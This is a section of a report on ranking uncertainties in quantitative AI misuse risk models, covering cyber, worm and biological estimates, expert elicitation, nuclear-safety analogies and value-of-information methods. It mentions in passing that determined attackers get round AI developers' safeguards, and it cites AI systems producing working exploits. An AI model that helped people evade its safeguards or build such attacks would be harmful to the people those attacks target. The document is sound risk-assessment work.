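Quantitative estimates of biological risk use a similar chain, but some start further along it. Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti (2025) and by Halstead and Righetti (2025) that starts from an assumed result, for instance that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. The work then estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become.

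Assuming a fixed uplift makes the estimate easier to discuss and lets a later trial supply the actual value. But a sensitivity analysis of the rest of the chain would then attribute none of the uncertainty in the final estimate to the uplift. If the real effect could be anywhere from 1 to 20 percentage points, the uplift may well be the largest source of uncertainty. An analyst would have to replace the fixed value with a range before ranking the inputs.

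Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) take a coarser approach, which Murray and colleagues also describe. They multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that harm follows, and they express likelihoods in bands that span orders of magnitude. These bands present weak evidence honestly, but they are a poor basis for ranking the inputs. If an analyst gave each of the three probabilities one tenfold band and treated every value in the band as equally likely on a log scale, each would contribute 0.44 to the log variance, so the inputs would tie because their bands were equally wide, whatever the experts believed.

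### Nuclear power

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study ranked contributors to the size of the risk, not to its uncertainty. It found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor failures rather than the catastrophic ones regulators had concentrated on. Critics attacked its probabilities, and in 1979 the NRC partly rejected its findings. That same year, minor failures of this kind led to a serious accident at a Three Mile Island reactor.

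One accident is weak evidence for a ranking, but it illustrates why a ranking can be more reliable than the figure it comes from. If a model underestimates the frequency of every accident by a factor of ten, its total is also ten times too low, but the order of the accidents stays the same. Similarly, an AI risk model would still rank its scenarios correctly if its estimate of the number of attackers were wrong by the same factor in all of them. The order could change if the error were mainly in the number of sophisticated attackers.

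In the NRC's later State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) project, researchers first produced best estimates of the consequences of severe accidents, then varied the inputs to examine the uncertainty in those estimates. *Summary of the Uncertainty Analyses for the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses Project* (Ghosh, Bixler and colleagues, 2022) brings the results together. One of the analyses covered a long loss of electrical power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, assuming the staff could not bring the accident under control.

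Much depended on a safety relief valve, which opens and closes again and again to let out steam. According to the NRC, the simulated accidents fell into three groups:

- The valve fails early by chance.
- The valve lasts until heat makes it fail, and the main steam line holds.
- The valve lasts until heat makes it fail, and the hot steam line slowly deforms and ruptures.

The original best estimate had covered only the first group. The uncertain inputs changed the course of the accident, and some of the sampled accidents could release more radioactive material than that estimate. The projected consequences were still far smaller than in earlier projections, and the NRC kept its conclusions about the accident's overall severity.

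Groups like these complicate a ranking. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the valve has a 50% chance of failing early, which releases 1 unit of radioactive material. If the valve lasts, the release is 2 units when the steam line holds and 6 units when it ruptures, and the line has a 40% chance of being weak enough to rupture. The valve's first-order index is then 47% and the steam line's is 27%. The remaining 27% of the variance comes from their interaction, because the strength of the line matters only if the valve lasts. An analyst who had fixed the valve at early failure, as in the original best estimate, would have given the steam line an index of zero.

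Besides using statistics, the NRC's researchers examined individual simulated accidents to see why they had turned out differently. An analyst can do the same with an AI chain by labelling each draw with the course the attack took, for example whether the AI system finished the attack alone or needed a skilled person to step in. The analyst can then rank the inputs within each group of draws to see whether one input determines which group a draw belongs to, and whether other inputs matter only in some groups.

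The Peach Bottom results cover one accident at one plant. A reactor with different valves and pipes could have a different leading input, even if the same researchers analysed it with the same software. AI risk models have the same limitation. A ranking of inputs for ransomware attacks on small companies is of little use for espionage by a state, where the attackers, targets and steps are all different.

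## Uncertainty the decomposition leaves out

The shares in a sensitivity analysis describe the model as the analyst wrote it. If the analyst fixes an input or gives it too narrow a range, the other inputs' shares rise to make up the total, so the results don't show that anything is missing.

SaferAI's cyber models hold at least one important factor fixed in this way. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of the AI system's capabilities, because determined attackers still seemed able to get round developers' safeguards. They therefore leave the probability of getting round the safeguards out of the product, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Suppose an analyst added this probability to the running example, R = N × p × H, and, knowing nothing more about it, treated all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its relative uncertainty, c², would be 0.33, compared with 0.28 for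 the number of attempts, N. On the log scale, its variance would be 1.00, as large as that of the loss per success, H.

### Ranges that are too narrow

In the running example, H has a log standard deviation of 1 and the largest first-order index in dollars, at 0.37. If overconfident experts gave a range that implied a log standard deviation of 0.5 instead, H's index would fall to 0.17, level with N's. The index of p, the probability of success, would rise from 0.13 to 0.37, so p would lead in dollars as well as on the log scale, where it already led. The mean loss would fall from $47 million to $32 million, and its standard deviation from $100 million to $41 million. The experts' overconfidence would therefore make the risk look smaller and less uncertain than it is, and direct attention to p instead of H.

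Psychologists have often found that ranges people call 90% certain contain the true value much less than 90% of the time. SaferAI uses four-number questions to try to reduce this overconfidence, but nobody can check the resulting ranges while the true values are unknown.

A survey on computer worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, offers some indirect evidence. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) questioned cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), with 17 to 21 respondents in each wave. From the experts' median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, they calculated expected damage of $2.4 billion in 2026, with a 90% interval from $470 million to $12 billion. They also asked about the total damage from all such worms, and the median expert's answer was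 about $15 billion, above the top of that interval. The superforecasters' answer of $10 billion was also above the top of their interval, $7.8 billion.

The second question also covered smaller attacks, but Halstead and Righetti doubt these could explain the gap, because the largest worms probably cause most of the damage. The interval probably understated how unsure the respondents were, although its width also depended on the researchers' assumption about damage per attack.

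Survey respondents also forecast when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of attack code within three months. The median expert said 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster 2029 or 2030 (the summary and the main text differ by a year). Anthropic's Claude Mythos then produced 181 working attacks on a set of Firefox flaws for which an earlier model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts look conservative, though they don't consider the threshold met. A median that looks too late suggests that experts can all be wrong in the same direction, an error that averaging their forecasts would not correct. It doesn't prove overconfidence, since an expert's full range may have included 2026.

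To test whether overconfident ranges affect the ranking, the analyst widens one range at a time and recalculates the indices. The amount of widening depends on the suspected overconfidence. If stated 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, the standard deviation of a normal distribution, or the log standard deviation of a lognormal one, should be about 1.6 times as large. The table applies this factor to the running example. For p, the factor multiplies the ordinary standard deviation, and the mean stays at 25%.

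| Range widened | First-order index of N | First-order index of p | First-order index of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| N | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| p | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| H | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

H ranks first in every row, but only narrowly when p has the wider range. The order of N and p changes. On the log scale, p ranks first, but widening H's range by just 17% puts H ahead.

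Widening ranges cannot show what happens if the leading input's range is already too wide, so the analyst should also find how narrow that range must be before the input no longer ranks first. For H in dollars, this happens at a log standard deviation of 0.69, which narrows the middle 90% from $0.19 million–$5.2 million to about $0.32 million–$3.1 million. A cybersecurity specialist can more easily judge whether losses above $3 million are plausible than whether an index of 0.37 is right.

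### What the formula leaves out

A chain's formula can be wrong even when its ranges are sensible, for example because it leaves out a way of causing harm. SaferAI models a single attack path in each scenario. For criminals who sell stolen login details, Murray and colleagues followed only one later use, ransomware, although buyers could use the details in other ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems, so such omissions are probably common.

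An omitted path can greatly affect the ranking even if it adds little to the mean. Suppose a path missing from the running example has a 2% chance of existing and would cost $700 million a year if it did. Including it would raise the mean loss by $14 million and add about as much variance as N, p and H together, roughly halving each of their shares.

Most current models also assume that defenders do not react. Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That may be right at first. For worms, Halstead and Righetti expect better AI to raise the risk in the short term, because it speeds up finding flaws and writing attacks and patches more than it speeds up installing patches on users' machines. They consider the longer-term effect ambiguous. If defences catch up within the year, an annual estimate based on the first few weeks could be far too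 high, and how quickly they catch up could be a leading source of uncertainty.

Jackson and colleagues describe several ways to represent such changes, including using separate quantities for successive periods and simulating how attackers and defenders respond to each other. All of them require estimating more inputs. The alternative is to keep the simple model and update it often, but participants in their workshop worried that too few people work on risk models to keep up.

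Scoring each attack step as a success or a failure loses information too. An intruder may get into a network quietly or may leave traces that make every later step harder. Suppose the chance of getting in is 60%, and the attacker then faces two more steps, each with an 80% chance of success after a quiet entry and a 40% chance after a noisy one. If a fifth of the successful entries are quiet, the whole attack succeeds 15% of the time. If four fifths are quiet, it succeeds 33% of the time. The attack is about twice as likely to succeed in the second case, but a model that records only success or failure at the first step has no input for this difference. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that partial success can also affect recovery costs, which would link the attack steps to the damage.

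### Making the structure an input

When there are a few plausible formulas, the analyst can add an input that selects which one each simulation run uses, and compute a sensitivity index for it as for any other input.

1. Write down the rival structures and give each a probability.
2. For every draw, choose a structure according to these probabilities and draw a value for every input that any of the structures uses.
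3. Calculate the risk figure with the chosen structure.
4. Store the name of the structure with the draw, and swap it like any other column when calculating the indices.

As an invented example, suppose attackers may respond to profit. The average gain per attempt is p × H, if criminals gain what victims lose. In the rival structure, attackers make N attempts when this gain is $250,000, and they double the number of attempts whenever it quadruples:

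R = N × √(p × H / $250,000) × p × H

With the same input distributions, the mean loss is $106 million under this formula and $47 million under the original. If the two formulas are equally likely, the switch between them has a first-order index of only 0.006, so learning which one is right would by itself reduce the variance of the loss very little. The switch's total index, which includes its interactions with the other inputs, is 0.34.

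The first-order index is tiny because N, p and H still produce a very wide spread under the rival formula. When all three are known, however, the choice of formula can matter a great deal. With 100 attempts, a 50% chance of success and $10 million per success, the original formula gives $500 million and the rival gives $2.2 billion. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would drop the rival formula and with it most of the worst outcomes. On the log scale, the switch between formulas has a total index of about 0.04.

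The probabilities in the first step are often guesses, and they affect the answer. If the analyst gave the profit-driven structure a probability of 10% instead of 50%, the total index of the switch would rise to 0.49, because the rare draws from the rival formula would differ noticeably from the other draws, which vary less. Averaging the two structures also makes no sense to a reader who is sure one of them is wrong. When nobody can defend the probabilities, it is better to report the risk figure and the ranking separately for each structure.

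The method can't account for structures that nobody has thought of. A structure missing from the list has zero probability, so it can't contribute to the switch's index. Adding an "other" category doesn't help, because the simulation has no formula for it. Murray and colleagues concede that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack need a different approach from theirs. If a known attack isn't attempted today, its baseline number of attempts is zero. Multiplying that baseline by AI's effect still gives zero, so the analyst has to justify an absolute number of attempts instead.

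### Detailed models against direct estimates

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, went further in an online discussion of SaferAI's models. Because of these problems, he suggested giving experts a full description of a new AI system and asking them to estimate the annual damage it would cause. They would still explain their reasoning, with calculations where useful, but a fixed formula would not determine the result.

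He starts from what he calls crucial considerations, each of which could massively change the estimate. Profitable attacks may attract many more attempts. Rising losses may lead companies to spend more on security, and attackers may run out of easy targets. Governments may intervene if the damage becomes very large. Defenders may use the same AI to find flaws in their own software. An expert who estimates the total directly can roughly account for all of this, while multiplying separately estimated factors leaves most of it out. On this view, estimating each factor accurately helps little if the formula combining them is badly wrong.

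Roger also thinks agreement on narrow questions can mislead. If experts agree on every factor but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine. The organisers chose a formula for combining them that most of the experts may reject, and the published range leaves out this disagreement. Roger says he does not know the field well, but guesses that most of the uncertainty is in the modelling.

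Jakub Kryś, a SaferAI researcher, replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. An expert asked to estimate total damage has to imagine the attackers, their targets, the defences and the response, and each expert may imagine something different. Their answers would mix disagreement about the risk with different readings of the question. With narrow questions, everyone considers the same scenario, so the remaining differences are more likely to be about the facts. Kryś also cited studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996 in which the more detailed approach led to better estimates, though he cautioned that they might not apply to AI risk.

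Kryś also argues that a single total can't show whether the damage comes from more attackers or more successful attacks, so it gives little help in choosing safeguards or evaluations. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts directly estimate probability distributions for the severity of harm from each of several risks over five years. Such a survey can show which risks worry experts most, but it doesn't break the estimates into factors, so an analyst can't divide the variance among them. Experts could say what they think drives the total, but Kryś argues that an explicit structure makes their disagreements clearer.

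Kryś and Roger disagree less than it appears. Kryś accepts that fixed defences are probably the biggest weakness of current models, and that errors in combining the answers might cancel the benefit of asking narrow questions. He also had no good reply to the possibility that letting experts imagine their own scenarios usefully averages over many assumptions. Roger wants better data on narrow questions, as long as people can weigh it against everything else they know. They still disagree about whether a rigid formula introduces larger errors than people make when they do the whole calculation in their heads.

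The worm study comes closest to a comparison, because Halstead and Righetti used direct questions to account for uncertainty about their model. They asked about an AI system that let moderately skilled hackers write powerful attack code and that anyone could download without safeguards. Under their risk model, this system would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Asked directly, the median expert raised the probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage by a factor of 3.5, to 41%, and the median superforecaster tripled it to 15%. Expected total damage rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster.

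The direct answers therefore agreed fairly well on the proportional increase, but the baseline totals were about ten times the historical average. Halstead and Righetti considered these totals implausible and gave them less weight. This counts against relying on bottom-line judgments alone, at least for absolute amounts.

The study also shows a case that Roger's argument does not cover. The experts, superforecasters and researchers mostly agreed on the order of magnitude of the risk, but they disagreed substantially about how willing states are to launch worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Nobody would have noticed this disagreement without narrow questions. It also means that the ranking of the inputs depends heavily on whose answers go into the model, even when the total does not.

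None of this shows which approach predicts better. The respondents had read an earlier version of the report, so their direct answers were not independent of its reasoning. The researchers chose the model's damage range themselves. The model also covered only the first major worm, while one of the direct questions covered all of them.

A proper comparison would randomly assign experts to two groups and ask both about outcomes that will be known within a year, such as the number of ransomware victims in a given country. One group would answer narrow questions for a model, and the other would estimate the outcome directly. Researchers would compare the two sets of forecasts across many outcomes, checking which were closer and whether the stated ranges contained the truth as often as claimed. A third group could see the model's result and adjust it, which is close to what Roger wants. The outcomes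 should be counts rather than dollar losses, because Jackson and colleagues report that damage estimates for past incidents vary widely between sources.

The test should also cover attribution, since a model could forecast the total well for the wrong reasons. After collecting the forecasts, the researchers could reveal the true value of one factor, such as the number of attempts, and see whether the revised forecasts improved as much as that factor's index had implied. Kryś wants to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to correct the detailed model, but SaferAI had not done so because it lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

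Until someone runs such a test, an analyst with both kinds of estimate can multiply the chain by a discrepancy factor and base the factor's spread on how far the two estimates typically differ. In the running example, the log variance of the three inputs is 2.6. If a typical discrepancy is a factor of three, and the analyst treats that as one log standard deviation, the discrepancy factor adds 1.2, about a third of the new total. If a typical discrepancy is a factor of ten, it adds 5.3, or two thirds. These shares let the analyst include uncertainty about the formula in the ranking, but they are rough, because the discrepancy includes errors in the direct estimates and misses any error that both approaches share.

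### How the level of detail affects the ranking

A ranking also depends on how finely the analyst divides the inputs. Suppose H in the running example is a product of five independent lognormal factors, such as the size of the victim and the share of its business that stops. Each has a log variance of 0.2, so the distributions of H and R stay the same, but the ranking changes.

| Input | First-order index in dollars | Share on the log scale |
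|---|---|---|
| N | 0.06 | 10% |
| p | 0.13 | 52% |
| Each of the five parts of H | 0.05 | 8% |
| All five parts of H as a group | 0.37 | 38% |

When risk is measured in dollars, ranking the inputs individually puts p first and every part of H last, although H as a whole contributes far more to the variance than p does. Using total indices does not fix this, because each part of H has a total index of 0.22, below N's 0.27 and p's 0.46, while H as a whole has 0.77.

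Splitting an input can also change its uncertainty. If H is a sum of five equally large costs, an analyst might give each cost the same relative uncertainty that H had before. Treating the costs as independent then lets high and low values offset each other, and c² for H falls from 1.72 to 0.34. H's first-order index drops to 0.20, and p has the highest, at 0.34. If the costs tend to rise together, because a badly prepared company pays more for everything, this reduction isn't real. Before comparing rankings at different levels of detail, the analyst should check that the combined parts still give the range experts consider plausible for the whole.

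More detail can help. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert may have to judge a step that attackers repeat several times while keeping all the repetitions in mind, and they suggest breaking such questions down further. But each extra question makes the step look less important when inputs are listed individually, even if the answers become more accurate.

Analysts can fix this by publishing grouped indices next to the single ones. They should choose the groups before the calculation, for example SaferAI's four risk factors, and keep them the same when someone adds detail to one of them. They should also state how many inputs each group contains. Readers can then see whether a group ranks high because of one very uncertain input or many that each contribute a little, and whether an input ranks low only because the analyst split it.

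## Choosing what to measure next

The input that contributes the most variance can be a poor choice for further study, because its value may be impossible to learn, too costly to measure or irrelevant to the decision. Oakley (2009), in *Decision-theoretic sensitivity analysis for complex computer models*, warns that uncertainty measured as variance may not match uncertainty about the best decision.

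Chance variation is the clearest example of an uncertainty that nobody can resolve in advance. In *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) work through a hypothetical choice between three protection systems. Knowing the heaviest future load in advance would be worth €1.9 million, about twice as much as learning every uncertain parameter of the model. They leave the load out of their ranking because it is a matter of chance.

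### The value of learning one input

Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, proposed using value of information to measure sensitivity in medical decisions. They objected that existing measures reflected only how likely a decision was to change. Value of information also includes how much the change would be worth.

For a choice between actions with uncertain costs, the value of learning input X is

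V(X) = lowest expected cost now − E[lowest expected cost once X is known]

The calculation has two steps:

1. For each value X might have, find the action with the lowest expected cost, leaving the other inputs uncertain. Average these lowest costs over the distribution of X.
2. Subtract that average from the expected cost of the action that looks best now.

With benefits instead of costs, the two terms in the subtraction swap places. The result is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what they learned. It is also an upper limit on the value of any study of X alone.

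Suppose a government could prevent the whole loss in the running example, R = N × p × H, with a safeguard that costs $200 million a year. The mean loss is $46.7 million, so the government would not buy the safeguard based on what it knows now.

Learning only the probability of success, p, would be worth nothing because it could not change the decision about the safeguard. With N and H still uncertain, the expected loss is $187 million × p, which is less than the cost of the safeguard even if every attempt succeeds.

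If the loss per success is H, the expected loss is 28.3 × H. The safeguard pays for itself if H is above $7.06 million, which has a probability of 2.5%. In those cases it saves an average of $113 million a year more than it costs, so learning H exactly is worth about $2.9 million a year. The safeguard would also pay for itself if the number of attempts, N, exceeded 485, but the probability of that is less than 0.1%, and learning N is worth about $25,000.

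Although p ranks first on the log scale and second in dollars, it is the only input for which further measurement has no value in this decision. The safeguard is justified only if the expected loss is at least 4.3 times the present mean, and p can be at most 4 times its own mean.

A cheaper safeguard changes the results. All values in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

| Cost of safeguard | Best choice now | Learning N | Learning p | Learning H | Learning all three |
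|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Do without | 0.02 | 0 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| 100 | Do without | 0.9 | 2.2 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| 50 | Do without | 8.0 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 23.1 |
| 10 | Buy | less than 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Information is worth most when the safeguard costs close to the mean loss, because the decision is then easiest to change. If the safeguard costs less than about $18 million, learning p is worth more than learning H. The government would buy a safeguard at that price without more information, so learning more helps only if it shows that losses are too small to justify the purchase. Learning p is more useful for this because p has the longer lower tail.

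These figures assume that the government compares expected dollars and that the safeguard works perfectly. A safeguard that prevents half the loss for $100 million leads to the same choices as a perfect one for $200 million, but each value of information is halved. If nobody knows what share of the loss the safeguard prevents, that share is another input to consider studying.

### Real decisions with large indices and no value

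Straub and colleagues compared first-order indices with the value of learning each input for a possible flood basin on the Danube, using a model that was still under development. The basin would cost €41.8 million and prevent an expected €48.5 million of damage. The ratio of indirect to direct damage had a first-order index of 34%, and learning it was worth €215,000. When they lowered the discount rate from 2% to 1%, which gives future benefits more weight, the first-order indices stayed the same, but the value of learning any input fell to practically zero because the basin was now so clearly worthwhile.

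They also compared three Swiss sites for a nuclear waste repository by the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock rises had a large first-order index at every site. But the same site remained the safest whatever that rate was, so learning the rate had no value for this choice. Learning the other inputs had no value either. This result is more useful than any ranking of the inputs to someone deciding whether to pay for more geological studies, though it depends on the model's formula.

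The running example depends just as much on its formula. In the rival structure from the previous section, higher profits attract more attempts. If that formula is right, the expected loss exceeds $200 million whenever p is above about 43%, and learning p alone is worth about $20 million a year instead of nothing. An analyst should repeat the calculation for each plausible structure before advising against studying an input.

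Variance shares give the right answer for one kind of decision, which is choosing a single estimate of R when the penalty grows with the square of the error. The best estimate is then the mean. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021) show in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* that, in this case, the value of learning an input is proportional to its first-order index.

Decisions on a sliding scale can come close to this. When Straub and colleagues let the strength of the protection system vary continuously, the value of learning each of the three inputs was 47%, 39% and 6% of the value of learning everything. Their first-order indices were 30%, 26% and 2%, which rank the inputs in the same order. A security budget is more like this case than a yes-or-no choice is.

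Murray and colleagues describe the most valuable experiments as those that could most change the uncertainty about the risk. Using this criterion to decide whether to release or withhold one AI system could mean spending money on measuring the wrong input.

### Inputs that matter only together

At a safeguard cost of $200 million, learning p alone is worth nothing and learning H alone is worth $2.9 million, but learning both is worth $6.1 million, because if H turns out to be high, whether the safeguard is worth its cost depends on p. The value of learning two inputs together can therefore be more than the sum of their separate values. It can also be less, as in the table at a cost of $50 million, where learning either of two inputs might be enough to settle the decision.

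If the government has time for two studies in a row, it should study H first and then decide whether to study p. If H is below about $1.8 million, even p = 1 would not justify the safeguard, so there is no reason to study p. There is a 28% chance that H is higher, in which case a study of p would be worth about $11 million a year on average.

### Calculating the value from stored draws

An ordinary Monte Carlo sample is enough for these calculations. To find the value of learning H, the analyst slices the draws by H and averages R within each slice, as for a first-order index. The lowest expected cost in each slice is the smaller of that average and $200 million. The analyst then averages these lowest costs and uses the result in the second step above. *An Efficient Method for Computing Single-Parameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Strong and Oakley, 2013) covers this single-input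 case.

Slicing on several inputs at once would leave too few draws in each cell. *Value of Information* (2017) describes a method by Strong, Oakley and Brennan that fits a flexible regression of each action's loss on the inputs of interest. The fitted values replace the slice averages, so the analyst doesn't need a new simulation for every combination of values.

Both methods tend to overstate small values, because an action can look cheapest in a slice by chance. With 1,000 draws and 50 slices, the slice with the highest values of p has an expected loss of about $149 million and a standard error of about $50 million. In some samples, its average will exceed $200 million by chance, and measuring p will seem to have value. The analyst can avoid this by using half of the draws to choose the action and the other half to calculate its cost.

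### Studies that do not settle the question

Real studies reduce the uncertainty in an input but don't eliminate it. A survey of ransomware victims might produce an estimate of H that is typically wrong by a factor of 2.7, or one log standard deviation. The experts' earlier estimate was equally uncertain, so combining the two would halve the variance of log H.

Straub and colleagues estimate the value of such a study by treating its result as an extra input. For each stored draw, the analyst simulates the estimate the study would produce if that draw's value of H were true. The analyst then sorts the draws by the simulated estimate instead of by H and continues as before.

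| Typical error of the estimate of H | Log variance removed | Value with a $200 million safeguard | Value with a $50 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $2.9 million | $16.9 million |
| Factor of 1.6 | 80% | $1.8 million | $15.1 million |
| Factor of 2.7 | 50% | $0.5 million | $11.8 million |
| Factor of 7.4 | 20% | $0.006 million | $7.0 million |

A rough study has much of the value of a perfect one when the decision is nearly balanced. Otherwise, only strong evidence can change the choice, and halving the log variance of H provides only about a sixth of the value of learning H exactly.

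A study's value also has to exceed its cost, according to *Identifying key parameters in cost-effectiveness analysis using value of information*. A $1 million survey with a typical error of a factor of 2.7 would be a bad purchase for the $200 million safeguard but an excellent one for the $50 million safeguard. The annual values apply only while the study's answer stays valid, which may be less than a year if the answer depends on a particular AI system.

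### Comparing the available studies

Each kind of study informs different inputs.

| Study | What it mainly informs | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| More evaluation runs | Capability score | Judge, harness and scoring rule |
| Another judge model | Capability score, if models do the grading | Harness, scoring rule and errors shared by all judges |
| More experts | Any risk factor | Errors that the experts share |
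| Uplift trial | Probability of success | Number of attackers, damage, other AI systems |
| Incident data | Number of attacks, damage per success | Effects of AI systems not yet in use |

To compare the value of more answers with that of more judges, suppose that the error in the capability score multiplies R by an independent lognormal factor with a mean of 1, and that the safeguard costs $200 million. In the invented pilot for a single judge, going from 30 to 300 answers cuts the variance of the score by about a fifth, while adding two judges cuts it by more than half. If log risk rises by 0.1 per point of the score, the extra answers are worth about $9,000 a year and the extra judges about $1.1 million. If it rises by 0.02 per point, both are worth practically nothing. The evaluator should therefore estimate how much log risk rises per point before paying for either.

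Adding experts may not narrow the range. If a simulation weights all experts equally, as SaferAI's does, doubling an evenly divided panel only measures the split more precisely. Evidence that would settle the disagreement is more useful. In SaferAI's first study, for example, the two discussion groups disagreed about whether success at hacking exercises carries over to real malware, and an uplift trial could test a closely related question.

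An uplift trial compares how well people perform a task with and without the AI system. Murray and colleagues consider such trials the most comprehensive evidence about an AI system, along with red-teaming, in which specialists try to elicit harmful behaviour. But both are expensive, and their results apply to one system and soon become obsolete. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat on new systems, although they provide less evidence about real attacks. Expert studies are also expensive, since a single risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from each expert.

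Incident data look attractive in the running example because one source could inform both N and H. *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* groups its inputs by whether a single study could supply them. With the $200 million safeguard, learning N and H together is worth $4.4 million a year, 50% more than learning H alone. An uplift trial that revealed p exactly would add another $3.4 million, but it would be worth nothing without the incident data.

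Those are upper limits, and existing incident data fall far short of them. Murray and colleagues find that incident reports involving AI are too scarce for reliable statistics, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the public incident databases are voluntary and hard to combine. Records of ordinary ransomware attacks could still narrow the estimate of damage per successful attack, since AI may change that damage less than it changes the number of attacks. For this safeguard, starting with those records is probably better than starting with an uplift trial, but the order could easily be different for another decision.

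### A checklist for rankings

Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to present AI risk estimates so that they are useful for decisions and still convey the uncertainty. The EU Code of Practice accepts anything from a probability distribution to a label such as "moderate". Nobody can calculate variance shares from a label, so the checklist below is for estimates that come with distributions.

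| Item | What the analyst should report | What the reader should check |
|---|---|---|
| Output and scale | The exact quantity, its period, and whether the analysis uses dollars, logarithms or a threshold | Does the output mix chance variation with epistemic uncertainty? Does the leader change on another scale? |
| Input ranges | Every distribution and where it came from | Which range would have to change, and by how much, to displace the leading input? |
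| Dependence | Shared inputs, correlations and how the simulation combines experts | Does the same error enter at several stages as if it were independent? |
| Measure | The name of the index, and both first-order and total indices if it is a Sobol analysis | Is someone reading total or delta indices as percentages of the uncertainty? |
| Confidence intervals | The number of draws, an interval for each index and the result with a second random seed | Do the leading inputs differ by more than sampling error? |
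| Fixed inputs | Every quantity held at one value, with the reason | Is the capability score fixed? Are safeguards or defences? |
| Rival structures | Results under each plausible formula, and for groups of inputs as well as single ones | Would another formula, or a different way of splitting the inputs, change the order? |
| Decision | The available actions, their costs and the value of learning each input | Could any plausible value of the leading input change the choice? |
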